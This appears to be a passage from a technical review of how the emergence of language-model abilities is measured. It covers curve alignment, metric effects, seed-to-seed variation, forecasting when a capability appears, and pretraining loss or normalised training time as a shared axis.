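The simplest example is a token probability that rises in a straight line, $f(t)=t$, and a metric that requires five right tokens, $g(x)=x^5$. The warp is then $\gamma(t)=t^5$, and the score reaches one half at 0.87 on the axis instead of at 0.50. (This warp has zero slope at the start, so it is a limit of smooth warps, but that doesn't change either distance.) The phase distance is

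$$
d_p = \arccos\int_0^1\sqrt{5t^4}\,dt = \arccos\frac{\sqrt5}{3} \approx 0.73 ,
$$

or about 42°. That is larger than the phase distances of 0.44 and 0.46 for the delayed ramp and the steepened ramp, even though here the models and their outputs are identical. Someone who knew only that the amplitude distance was 0 and the phase distance 0.73 could easily conclude that a second model family had learned the task later.

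The proof needs $g$ to leave the first and last scores unchanged, which it doesn't do in the table of five-token answers. From the smallest model to the largest, the token probability rises by 0.45 and accuracy rises by 0.74. The amplitude distance between the two curves is $\sqrt{0.74}-\sqrt{0.45}\approx0.19$. When a study covers only part of the rise, alignment therefore counts some of the metric's effect as a difference in amplitude, which is no more correct than counting it as a difference in timing.

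When two families are scored on the same test and $f_1=f_2\circ\gamma$, then $g\circ f_1=g\circ f_2\circ\gamma$, so the same warp aligns the two families under both metrics. A family that reaches a token probability of 0.9 with a third of the other's compute also reaches 59% accuracy on five tokens with a third of the compute. Researchers can therefore compare the timing of two families without agreeing on how strict the metric should be, as long as they use the same metric for both. If a researcher scored an older family by exact match and a newer one with partial credit, the newer one would seem to be ahead even if it had made no progress.

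However, many real metrics are not increasing functions of one another. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's paper, examines this problem across five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model's score on a multiple-choice question begins as the log probability of the right option. Turning this into a probability preserves the order of the models. The next step divides that probability by the total probability of all the options, so the score also depends on how much probability the wrong options get.

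Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly, but fails if it puts the rest on a single wrong option. The same probability can lead to either result, so no function $g$ connects the two scores. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between log probability and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After the division, it was above 0.75 for only 40%. A metric that depends on the wrong options can add dips to a curve that only rose before, or affect two families differently, and so change amplitude as well as phase.

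*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of a hard cutoff. A hidden score rises evenly with the logarithm of scale, and the benchmark records a 0 until that score passes a threshold and a 1 after that. This $g$ is a step and has no inverse, so no warp can reproduce it. The recorded score has a true jump although the hidden one has none. A test for jumps would therefore also need to rule out jumps created by the metric. Averaging over many questions with different thresholds would turn the jump back into a continuous rise.

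### Rescoring and larger tests

Alignment can't separate the metric's effect from the models' because it works on the finished curve. To separate them, researchers can rescore the same model answers with a continuous metric and leave the scale axis unchanged. If a steep rise then becomes gradual, the original metric contributed to the steepness.

The result depends on the choice of continuous metric. Berti and colleagues object to edit distance for arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 may be only one token away from it despite being off by 7,000. A metric from Zhao and colleagues stays closer to exact match. It takes the highest token loss in each correct answer and averages these losses over the test. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.1, it can't have more than a 10% chance of producing the whole answer, however well it does on the others. The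 metric therefore still reflects the need to get every token right, but it has no threshold.

A second check is to measure the small models more precisely. Suppose a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.2. Its true accuracy on five-token answers is 0.032%, and on a test of 100 questions it would score zero 97% of the time. The test would need about 9,400 questions for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. On an ordinary test, a slow improvement at this level looks like a flat line followed by a sudden start.

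Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model scored above chance, including the smallest. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as $p^L$ predicts. They plotted these results with a logarithmic vertical axis, which Berti and colleagues say makes the rise look smoother than it is. For some answer lengths, accuracy still rose from under 10% to nearly 100% within about a tenfold increase in parameters. The larger test refutes the claim that the small models lacked the ability entirely and makes a forecast more plausible, but it doesn't make the rise any less steep.

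Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates more precisely without writing new questions. Their program samples answers to each question until one or two are right, up to about 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of right answers by the number of attempts. This let them measure success rates of around 0.001% in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

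They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. The best of their four results was on HumanEval, a programming test, where they predicted 5.987% and measured 5.990%. For a second series of models, trained on other data, they predicted 4.40% on the same test and measured 4.28%. On Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as emergent, the forecast of 0.31% was about a fifth too high. Forecasts this close are still strong evidence that a flat line can hide usable information. But the method works only where guesses are almost never right, because on multiple-choice questions the noise from lucky guesses can obscure a small improvement.

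Results from larger models support the general form of the curve but give little evidence about its beginning. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports results on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters. After adjusting for guessing, minus the logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of compute, which is the form of the $p^L$ formula with compute in place of parameters. For models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The fit excluded scores less than 5 points above chance because they were too noisy. The formula also fitted multiple-choice tests, where a right answer doesn't require a chain of right tokens, so a good fit doesn't confirm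 the explanation behind $p^L$.

### Objections and replies

The formula treats the tokens of an answer as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not, but say the approximation still gives curves like the published ones. Independence isn't needed for a single question, because the chance of sampling a given sequence of tokens is exactly the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens being right. The formula can go wrong when it uses one average probability for a whole test. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a 0.6 probability of getting each token right on the rest. The average is 0.8, so the formula predicts an accuracy of 33% on five-token answers, but the true accuracy is 54%. Hu and colleagues avoid this error in their best forecasts by fitting a separate curve to each question.

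Other critics accept the mathematics but think it concerns the wrong quantity. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is arbitrary and unhelpful. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete in training, whose jump height grows steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Long chains of reasoning resemble the hurdle because one wrong step can ruin the result. Researchers also may not know how to break a task into steps before a model has solved it.

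Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they know of no study of whether people judge answers by a threshold. For a developer worried about a dangerous skill, success at the whole task usually matters most, and a smooth curve of partial credit helps only if it predicts that success. Wei accepted this use of smooth metrics but had seen no substantial evidence that they could predict exact-match scores. Hu and colleagues have since provided some with their forecasts, though only for small models. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine that the 2023 critique doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

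The Brier score had smoothed LaMDA's curves. But in the 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that when the wrong options entered the calculation, the score lost its correlation with compute, and using the Brier score didn't restore it. A metric can therefore remove an apparent jump without making the next model's score easier to forecast.

Hu and colleagues also proved a limit on what multi-step tasks can explain. If accuracy follows the $p^L$ formula, the logarithm of minus log accuracy falls in a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. If the steps improve at different rates, the hardest step eventually dominates and the line flattens. As long as each step follows a power law, the line can never get steeper. Yet it did get steeper on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, although the evidence is thin because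 each task had only 20 questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster and takes over, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial.

Some rises also stay abrupt under continuous metrics. Wei gives the example of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss bends sharply at a certain scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that two multiple-choice benchmarks showed the same turning point when rescored with the Brier score and the probability of the right answer. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how well models learned the facts, even when they measured loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*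 (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. These results are evidence that the rises are steep, but they don't show that the rises are discontinuous.

None of them contradicts the 2023 paper outright, because Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to come from the analysis, and they allow that others may be real. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) review later work and similarly conclude that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity of benchmark scores but can't eliminate it. Part of the remaining irregularity may come from chance in training, since Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds still fell into separate clusters when measured by the loss on the hardest token.

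## Sharp transitions at random times and the averages that hide them

A scoring rule can't explain why two runs of the same model, scored the same way, end up in different clusters. The seed also affects when a run learns a skill. Suppose each run takes only a few hundred steps to learn the skill, but some runs learn it early in training and others late. Their average then rises slowly, and anyone who sees only the average will conclude that the skill develops gradually. Alignment suits this problem best because the runs differ mainly in timing.

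### Two runs and their average

In the delay pair, with the axis now standing for training time, one run's score climbs from 0 to 1 between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other's between 0.6 and 0.7. Their plain average climbs to 0.5 by 0.3, stays there until 0.6 and reaches 1 at 0.7. The average therefore takes half the axis to climb, while each run takes a tenth, and it levels off at a score that each run passes in an instant.

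With more runs, the plateau disappears. If many such climbs start at points spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, the average rises in a nearly straight line with a slope of at most 2.5, a quarter of the slope of any single run. A set of runs that all followed this line would have the same average.

The elastic template looks quite different. For two curves at phase distance $\theta$, a stretch of length $a$ in one that matches a stretch of length $b$ in the other has this length in the centred template of Srivastava and colleagues:

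$$
\frac{(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2}{2+2\cos\theta} .
$$

For this pair, $\cos\theta\approx0.905$, which gives the following lengths.

| Part of the curve | First run | Second run | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the climb | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.392 |
| The climb | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| After the climb | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.503 |

The template is therefore a single ramp from about 0.39 to 0.50. Its width of 0.105 is close to the true width of 0.1, while the plain average's ramp is 0.5 wide.

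The amplitude distance between the two runs is zero, as it is for any two curves with the same total rise, so it does not show this. The template's width is informative because the centring rule places the template on a compromise between the two runs' original axes. If both runs had climbed gradually from 0.2 to 0.7, the template would have been 0.5 wide.

Sliding the runs until their half-way points meet is simpler and works slightly better. The runs reach those points at 0.25 and 0.65, and sliding both to 0.45 gives a ramp from 0.40 to 0.50, exactly 0.1 wide. Sliding also preserves each run's width, whereas the elastic template blends the widths. For the sharpening pair, whose widths are 0.1 and 0.5, the template's ramp is 0.28 wide, which matches neither run. An analyst should therefore report the width of every run, which requires no alignment.

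### Lining up learners at a criterion

Psychologists have known since the 1930s that averages can hide sharp transitions. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) recount William Estes's warning that infinitely many different individual learning curves could produce the same average. They illustrate it with 50 simulated learners. Each leaps from near 50% accuracy to near 100% at a random moment, but the average over learners rises gradually. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners at the block of trials where each began a long run of at least 83% correct, a method they credit to Hayes, the leap reappeared.

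Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) make the same case about laboratory animals in *Slow or sudden*, and add that averaging within a training session can hide a fast change even in one animal. Researchers who train artificial agents sometimes use the same remedy. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents search for a target and time out after 200 steps. The study starts each agent's learning curve where its average search first drops below 180 steps, which removes the long and variable period before the agent learns anything.

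Aligning learners at a criterion can also create an apparent jump when no one has improved. Suppose learners always have a 75% chance of answering correctly, and an analyst aligns them at their first block of six trials with at least five correct answers. Earlier blocks must have at most four correct answers, and they average 59%. The criterion block averages 89%, and later blocks return to 75%.

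Smith and Ell checked how much this effect had inflated their results for people, whose accuracy rose from about 55% to 96% between neighbouring blocks. They simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the criterion, 10,000 times each. Almost all of the leap was real, because people that close to guessing seldom meet the criterion by luck. A capability curve with a small rise and a short test would be more prone to this inflation. Elastic alignment increases the risk because warping a curve can match chance ups and downs along its whole length, whereas sliding it can match them at only one point.

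### The same model with hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. The models trained on short problems and then faced longer ones. In counting, for example, the training sequences had lengths of up to 30 and the test sequences had a length of 60. The researchers varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads in each layer. (An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.)

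At many model sizes, the addition runs fell into two clusters, one that failed on the longer problems and one that largely solved them. The most common score, or mode, jumped at a certain size, while the mean and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually. An invented example with four model sizes shows how this happens. Failed runs always score 5 and successful runs always score 90.

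| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 5 | 30.5 |
| Second | 45% | 5 | 43.3 |
| Third | 55% | 90 | 51.8 |
| Largest | 70% | 90 | 64.5 |

The only notable change between the second and third sizes is that the chance of success passes one half. A developer who trained one model per size would see a single clean jump, at any of three places, 39% of the time and a flat line 10% of the time. The remaining 51% of the time, the curve would fall at least once. Zhao and colleagues found the same variety in practice. With the same data and settings, the counting task gave a sudden scaling curve for seed 93 and a nearly straight one for seed 205.

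These curves are poorly suited to alignment, however, because the points on each one come from unrelated runs. If we warped the curves for seeds 93 and 205 to line them up, we would be treating chance differences between runs as differences in timing.

The loss on each answer's hardest token shows the same clusters, so exact-match scoring didn't create them. But one change was sudden for the whole population of runs. In the smallest addition models, no run could handle the longer problems. Once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer, a cluster of successful runs appeared, already well apart from the failures. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In counting, models with one layer never managed the longer sequences, whatever their width, although they were nearly perfect at the lengths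 they had trained on.

This is the best evidence so far for an onset at a fixed scale, though only within one training recipe. But even if 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could be as high as 1.5%. And because a model can't have two and a half layers, there is no way to test whether the change between two layers and three was continuous.

The share of successful runs can also fall as models grow. In four-layer counting models, the mean score fell and then recovered as width increased, while the mean of the successful runs improved throughout. Suppose failed runs score 10. If 60% of runs succeed at one size and score 80, the mean is 52. If 40% succeed at the next size and score 90, the mean is 42. In an alignment, this dip would appear as a difference in amplitude, even though the successful runs improved. When a study has only one run per size, as with PaLM's fall and recovery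 on Hindsight Neglect, an unlucky run could also produce a dip.

### Clusters in a pretrained model

Pretraining hundreds of large models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different reinitialisations per mixture.

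For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, the result depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

- At 5%, most runs scored close to zero.
- At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

The version with 1.5 billion parameters no longer had a failing cluster at the 10% mixture. It had two clusters at mixtures with fewer MMLU questions, though according to an appendix, those experiments used 20 seeds per mixture.

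To check whether the two clusters could be due to chance, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss at the 10% mixture. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data and measures the largest gap, called the dip, between its cumulative distribution and that of the data. The dip was too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001). General pretraining loss formed one smooth peak across runs of the same kind, so the clusters were specific to the task.

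However, these clusters differ mainly in whether the models had learned the multiple-choice format. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, and a score near zero means that the model doesn't produce a valid answer. The runs also shared almost all their pretrained weights, so they are weak evidence of how much full pretraining runs would vary.

A third experiment used a grammar task in which models turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule of English and a simpler wrong one. With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster around 70% on examples where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models thus applied a rule more consistently, though not always the correct one. The mean can also change abruptly. It jumped from near zero to about 80% when the researchers raised the share of sentences that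 favour the correct rule to 10%.

Runs also fall into two clusters outside language modelling. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs of one method escaped an early plateau and the other two stalled. The study reports the mean of the successful runs separately because an average over both groups is a "noisy summary".

Runs that never succeed also distort the template if they are included, and they have no rise to align. If five runs climb from 0 to 1 and five stay at 0, the average SRVF is half that of a successful run. Because a curve's total rise is the integral of its squared SRVF, the template climbs only to 0.25, while the plain average ends at 0.5, the share of runs that succeeded. An analyst should report that share and align only the runs that rise, though some of the others might have risen with more training.

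### When the skill arrives within a run

Alignment makes sense for checkpoints of a single run, because they show the same model at different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues experimented with repeated number sequences, using ten runs of the openly released Pythia models at each of five sizes. They defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right token the highest probability. All ten runs learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Onsets came earlier on average in larger models, but they were scattered across training even among runs of the same size.

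They then looked for a cause inside the models. An attention head's pattern is the set of weights it assigns to earlier tokens. In the number task, two of the important heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to focusing them, one on the previous token and the other on the token to copy. The researchers took the patterns from the first checkpoint with the skill and inserted them into the checkpoint before it, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the missing performance.

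The experiment shows that the rise reflects a real change in the model and that most of the other components were already present. It doesn't show how long the change took, because the attention patterns might have formed gradually between the two checkpoints.

In a synthetic task, a one-layer model had to predict 16 output bits, each dependent on three of 16 input bits. The total loss fell in steps, as the model learned different output bits at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the attention weights towards the right inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

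Onset also varied between examples of one task within the same run, so the researchers worked mostly with single examples. A benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, so its score can rise gradually even if the model learns to answer each question abruptly. Aligning the benchmark curves of several runs won't recover those abrupt rises, because each curve is already an average. Recovering them would require keeping the results for each question and aligning those instead.

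van der Wal and colleagues, who trained most of these runs, describe the training dynamics as highly consistent across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outliers. Their conclusion concerns general measures such as benchmark performance and the linguistic information in the models. It can hold even if the onset of a single skill varies a lot, but it is a reason not to expect every score to vary as much as the number task. All the models in these experiments were also small and the skills elementary, as Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge.

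### Forecasting the onset of each run

If onsets are scattered, a developer would want to predict when a capability will emerge in a particular run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to do this for induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Induction has a known precursor, an attention head that focuses on the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and recorded when the precursor formed and when induction appeared.

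The runs gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor formed a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they later gained induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the rise as it happened. Howe used 15 runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, which contained the onset of induction in all 15 of the other runs.

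A forecast also needs a low rate of false alarms. Howe therefore trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because the language had no repetition to learn from or because they had only one layer. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs. It was right for all 10 runs of a wider model and for 9 of 10 in a different artificial language, again without false alarms.

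The rule failed in two further experiments. In a language where attending to the previous token helps for other reasons, the precursor formed in all ten runs that couldn't learn induction. Requiring an early improvement on repeated text at the same time as the precursor removed all ten false alarms. In the other experiment, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and onset, so the rule could no longer use a fixed number of steps.

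Howe replaced it with a relative rule. Across 80 runs, the warning sign came at a median of 84% of the time to onset, so the new forecast places the onset at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The forecast was right for all five runs in a fresh test, but it is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is 1,375 steps, not much less than the 1,750 steps between the earliest and latest of the original 30 runs.

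Howe also had too few runs to estimate error rates precisely. Howe reports that the repaired alarm gave no false alarms in 33 runs that couldn't learn the skill, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Among other limits, Howe notes that the work covers one skill in very small models and that most skills of concern have no known precursor. A developer of a leading model also has only a single run, with no matching runs in which the skill is blocked. Still, the results are good evidence that onsets can be forecast, at least for a skill whose internal workings researchers already understand.

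Howe also examined five public Pythia models and found that induction appeared in all of them at about 2.1 billion tokens. The spacing of the checkpoints may partly explain that agreement. A Pythia step uses about two million tokens, so 2.1 billion tokens is step 1,000, and the checkpoint before it is step 512. Onsets at different steps between these two checkpoints would look identical.

### Two clusters and skipped values

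The statistical sign of a true jump is that runs fall into two clusters with none in between. Checking for this requires many runs but no curve alignment.

van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, worked out what such evidence can support for children. They studied when children understand that pouring a liquid into a glass of another shape doesn't change its amount. Their theory predicts several signs of a discontinuity, including two clusters of scores and a middle region where no stable state exists. They treat clusters and a sudden rise as necessary but not sufficient, because a fast continuous acceleration is very hard to distinguish from a true discontinuity by these signs.

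In van der Maas and Molenaar's data, 24 of 101 children tested 11 times over seven months showed a sharp improvement. After aligning these children's scores at the improvement, they found that a model with a step fit the scores well and that adding a steady trend made no significant difference. But aligning scores at each child's largest change makes a step more likely to appear. The tests were also about three weeks apart, so a child who learned steadily over two weeks could have produced the same data.

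The dip test is weaker evidence of skipped values than it may seem, because it tests only whether a distribution has more than one peak. If two equally large, bell-shaped clusters have centres three standard deviations apart, the distribution has two peaks, yet about 14% of the runs lie in the middle third of the gap between the centres. The result also depends on how evenly the runs are split between the clusters. For two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs, so it falls from 0.25 for an even split to 0.05 when 90% of runs succeed.

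Clusters among finished runs also show only that few runs end in the middle; a successful run might still have climbed through every intermediate score on its way up. Studying the climb requires looking at all the runs during training. Suppose each climb takes a length $w$ of the axis and the climbs begin evenly over a longer stretch $s$. Then at any moment in the middle of that stretch, a share $w/s$ of the runs is partway up. For the ramps of width 0.1 that begin between 0.2 and 0.6, the share is 25%. If the climbs were a hundred times shorter, the share would be 0.25%, and a sample of 200 runs would usually contain no run that was partway up. An empty middle therefore shows that the climb is short compared with the scatter of onsets, and gives an upper limit on its width.

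Checkpoint spacing similarly limits the inference, though scattered onsets help here. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a climb that takes 600 steps has a 40% chance of falling entirely between two of them, so a single run with no intermediate score is weak evidence of a sharp transition. If ten runs have onsets unrelated to the checkpoint schedule, the chance that all ten 600-step climbs fall between checkpoints is about one in 10,000. Ten runs without an intermediate score would show with 95% confidence that the climb takes less than about 260 steps, provided that it takes equally long in every run. A hundred such runs would lower the limit to about 30 steps, and more runs would lower it further, but never to zero.

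## Fixed axes and limited warps: loss, normalised training time and hints

If a program can use any warp, it can match any two rising curves with the same total rise, so a good match is no evidence that the curves have anything in common. A match is more informative when the alignment could have failed. Researchers can make failure possible by fixing the warp in advance, using a separate measurement such as the model's loss on general text, or by restricting the program to a few simple changes, such as sliding the axis or stretching it evenly.

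### Pretraining loss as the axis

A small model needs more training than a large one to reach the same loss. Plotting scores against loss instead of training time therefore warps the time axis differently for each model. These warps come from the loss on general text and are not estimated from the task scores.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, tested this kind of alignment on more than 30 models trained from scratch. All the models used the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint about every 43 billion. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each. The paper evaluated every model on twelve tests, six in each language,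 covering factual knowledge, reading, common sense, school and professional examinations, and mathematics.

When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against loss, the points from the three main models fell on one curve for each test. The same points formed separate curves on most tests when plotted against compute. Loss therefore accounted for differences between model sizes that compute did not.

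On eight of the twelve tests, the shared curves showed scores improving from the start. On the other four, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. These four were MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, and the mathematics test GSM8K in English and Chinese. The 28 smaller runs stayed close to guessing on all four. The shared threshold is striking, but the four tests are not all independent, since the Chinese GSM8K is a machine translation of the English one.

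This is good evidence for an onset at a fixed loss, provided that the training text stays the same. It is not evidence of a jump, because the curves bend at a loss of 2.2 and then pass through the intermediate scores.

The bend on MMLU and C-Eval remained under continuous metrics, although the Brier score had already been improving before it. Du and colleagues explain that this earlier improvement doesn't show that a model has learned anything about the task. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A 100% probability has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model is better calibrated, but neither uses the question. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model has learned something about the task, and the models they studied reached such scores only after the bend.

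Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo smoothed with the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, assuming that the published scores had been divided by the number of options.

### From a loss threshold to a model size

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Let $\eta$ be the threshold and rescale the score so that guessing gives 0. The score is then

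$$
\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}
$$

where $f$ increases as the loss $L$ falls. Like the definition of 2022, this doesn't require a jump, because $f$ can start from zero.

To turn the threshold into a model size, they use a scaling law for models trained on the same number of tokens:

$$
L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.
$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Setting $L(N)=\eta$ and solving for $N$ gives the smallest model with the ability:

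$$
N = N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.
$$

As an invented example, let $L_\infty=1.7$, $\alpha=0.25$ and $N_0$ be 100 million. A threshold of 2.2 then corresponds to $0.5^{-4}=16$ times $N_0$, or 1.6 billion parameters. A threshold of 2.1 would correspond to 3.9 billion, so a small error in the threshold leads to a large error in model size.

The formula also shows how an ability can always appear at the same loss but not at the same number of parameters. Training on less text raises $L_\infty$, the loss that even a very large model cannot get below. If $L_\infty$ rose from 1.7 to 1.9, a model would need 12 billion parameters instead of 1.6 billion to reach the threshold of 2.2. If $L_\infty$ were above 2.2, no model of any size could reach the threshold.

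A later experiment found similar thresholds in a much simpler setting. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers of four sizes on labelled pieces of several number sequences. When a label returned, the model had to resume the matching sequence. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but all four sizes began to improve at a squared-error loss of about 0.065. The ability to continue a sequence after seeing its first resumed value appeared at a higher loss, slightly above 0.1. In one version of the test, though, the "tiny" model began to improve at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

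Daniels and colleagues also encountered a limit to using loss as an axis. Late in training, the larger models overfitted, and their loss on new sequences rose again. The same loss then corresponds to two different moments in training, so converting training time to loss is no longer a warp.

### Where loss fails as an axis

Loss values from different families are hard to compare because they depend on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Testing every family on the same text gives a common axis, but the results then depend on which text is chosen.

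*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when scores were plotted against loss on C4. When scores were plotted against loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the axis reversed which group was ahead. The models and their test scores stayed the same, so the choice of text used to measure loss can make one group of models appear better than another.

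Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They looked for a close fit to

$$
y = a\,e^{cx}+b,
$$

where $x$ is the loss, $y$ is the task score and the other letters are constants. The formula makes the score a straight line in $e^{cx}$. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted it closely. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

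This percentage measures how often a simple formula describes the scores, not how often loss aligns models of different sizes. The bend in MMLU scores in the experiments by Du and colleagues would count against the formula, even though it occurred at the same loss for all three model sizes.

A failure to find a common curve can also come from the test format or the choice of models. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ showed no trend in that second study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

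### Normalised training time

Another fixed warp measures training as a fraction of the whole run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, applied it to loss curves. For a model with $p$ parameters that trains on $t^*(p)$ tokens in total, they rescale the loss as

$$
\ell(x,p)=\frac{L(x\,t^*(p),\,p)-L_0}{L(t^*(p),\,p)-L_0},
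$$

where $x$ is the fraction of training completed and $L_0$ is the irreducible loss. The formula divides the reducible loss at each moment by its value at the end. Every rescaled curve must therefore end at 1, but nothing forces the curves to agree before that.

The rescaled loss curves of different model sizes did agree in transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, which learned to predict small images or chess moves one part at a time. Qiu and colleagues call this agreement scaling collapse. When they gradually reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update) to zero, the rescaled curves differed less across model sizes than the loss curves of a single size did across random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training.

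The collapse depends on how training changes with model size. Qiu and colleagues chose the number of tokens that gives the lowest loss for the compute used, and adjusted the learning rate and starting weights to the width of the model. When they let the amount of training grow too quickly with model size, the curves separated. Keeping the same learning rate at every width also separated them, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical. So the alignment could detect a difference in training that barely showed in the final losses.

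A simple scaling law explains the collapse for a constant learning rate. Suppose the reducible loss is $t^{-\mu}+p^{-\nu}$, where $t$ is the number of training tokens. Spending compute optimally keeps the first term at $r=\nu/\mu$ times the second at the end of training. At fraction $x$, the first term is $x^{-\mu}$ times its final value, which gives

$$
\ell(x,p)=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}p^{-\nu}+p^{-\nu}}{r\,p^{-\nu}+p^{-\nu}}=\frac{r\,x^{-\mu}+1}{r+1}.
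$$

The number of parameters cancels out. For example, if both exponents are 0.5, every model's reducible loss after a quarter of its training is 1.5 times its final value.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same behaviour in language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. The curves collapsed onto a common curve only when the models shared three settings: the number of training tokens per parameter, the learning rate schedule, and how far back the optimiser averages past updates, as a fraction of the run. Meta's Llama 2 models differed from one another in the first and third settings, and their curves didn't collapse. One of Bergsma and colleagues' own runs left the common curve well before its raw loss began to rise, which alerted them to a numerical fault.

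These two studies concern loss, and a collapse in loss doesn't imply a collapse in task scores. Suppose three models follow the example above with both exponents at 0.5 and an irreducible loss of 1.7, and a skill appears when the loss falls below 2.2.

| Final loss | Final reducible loss | Share of training completed when the loss reaches 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 44% |
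| 2.0 | 0.3 | 18% |

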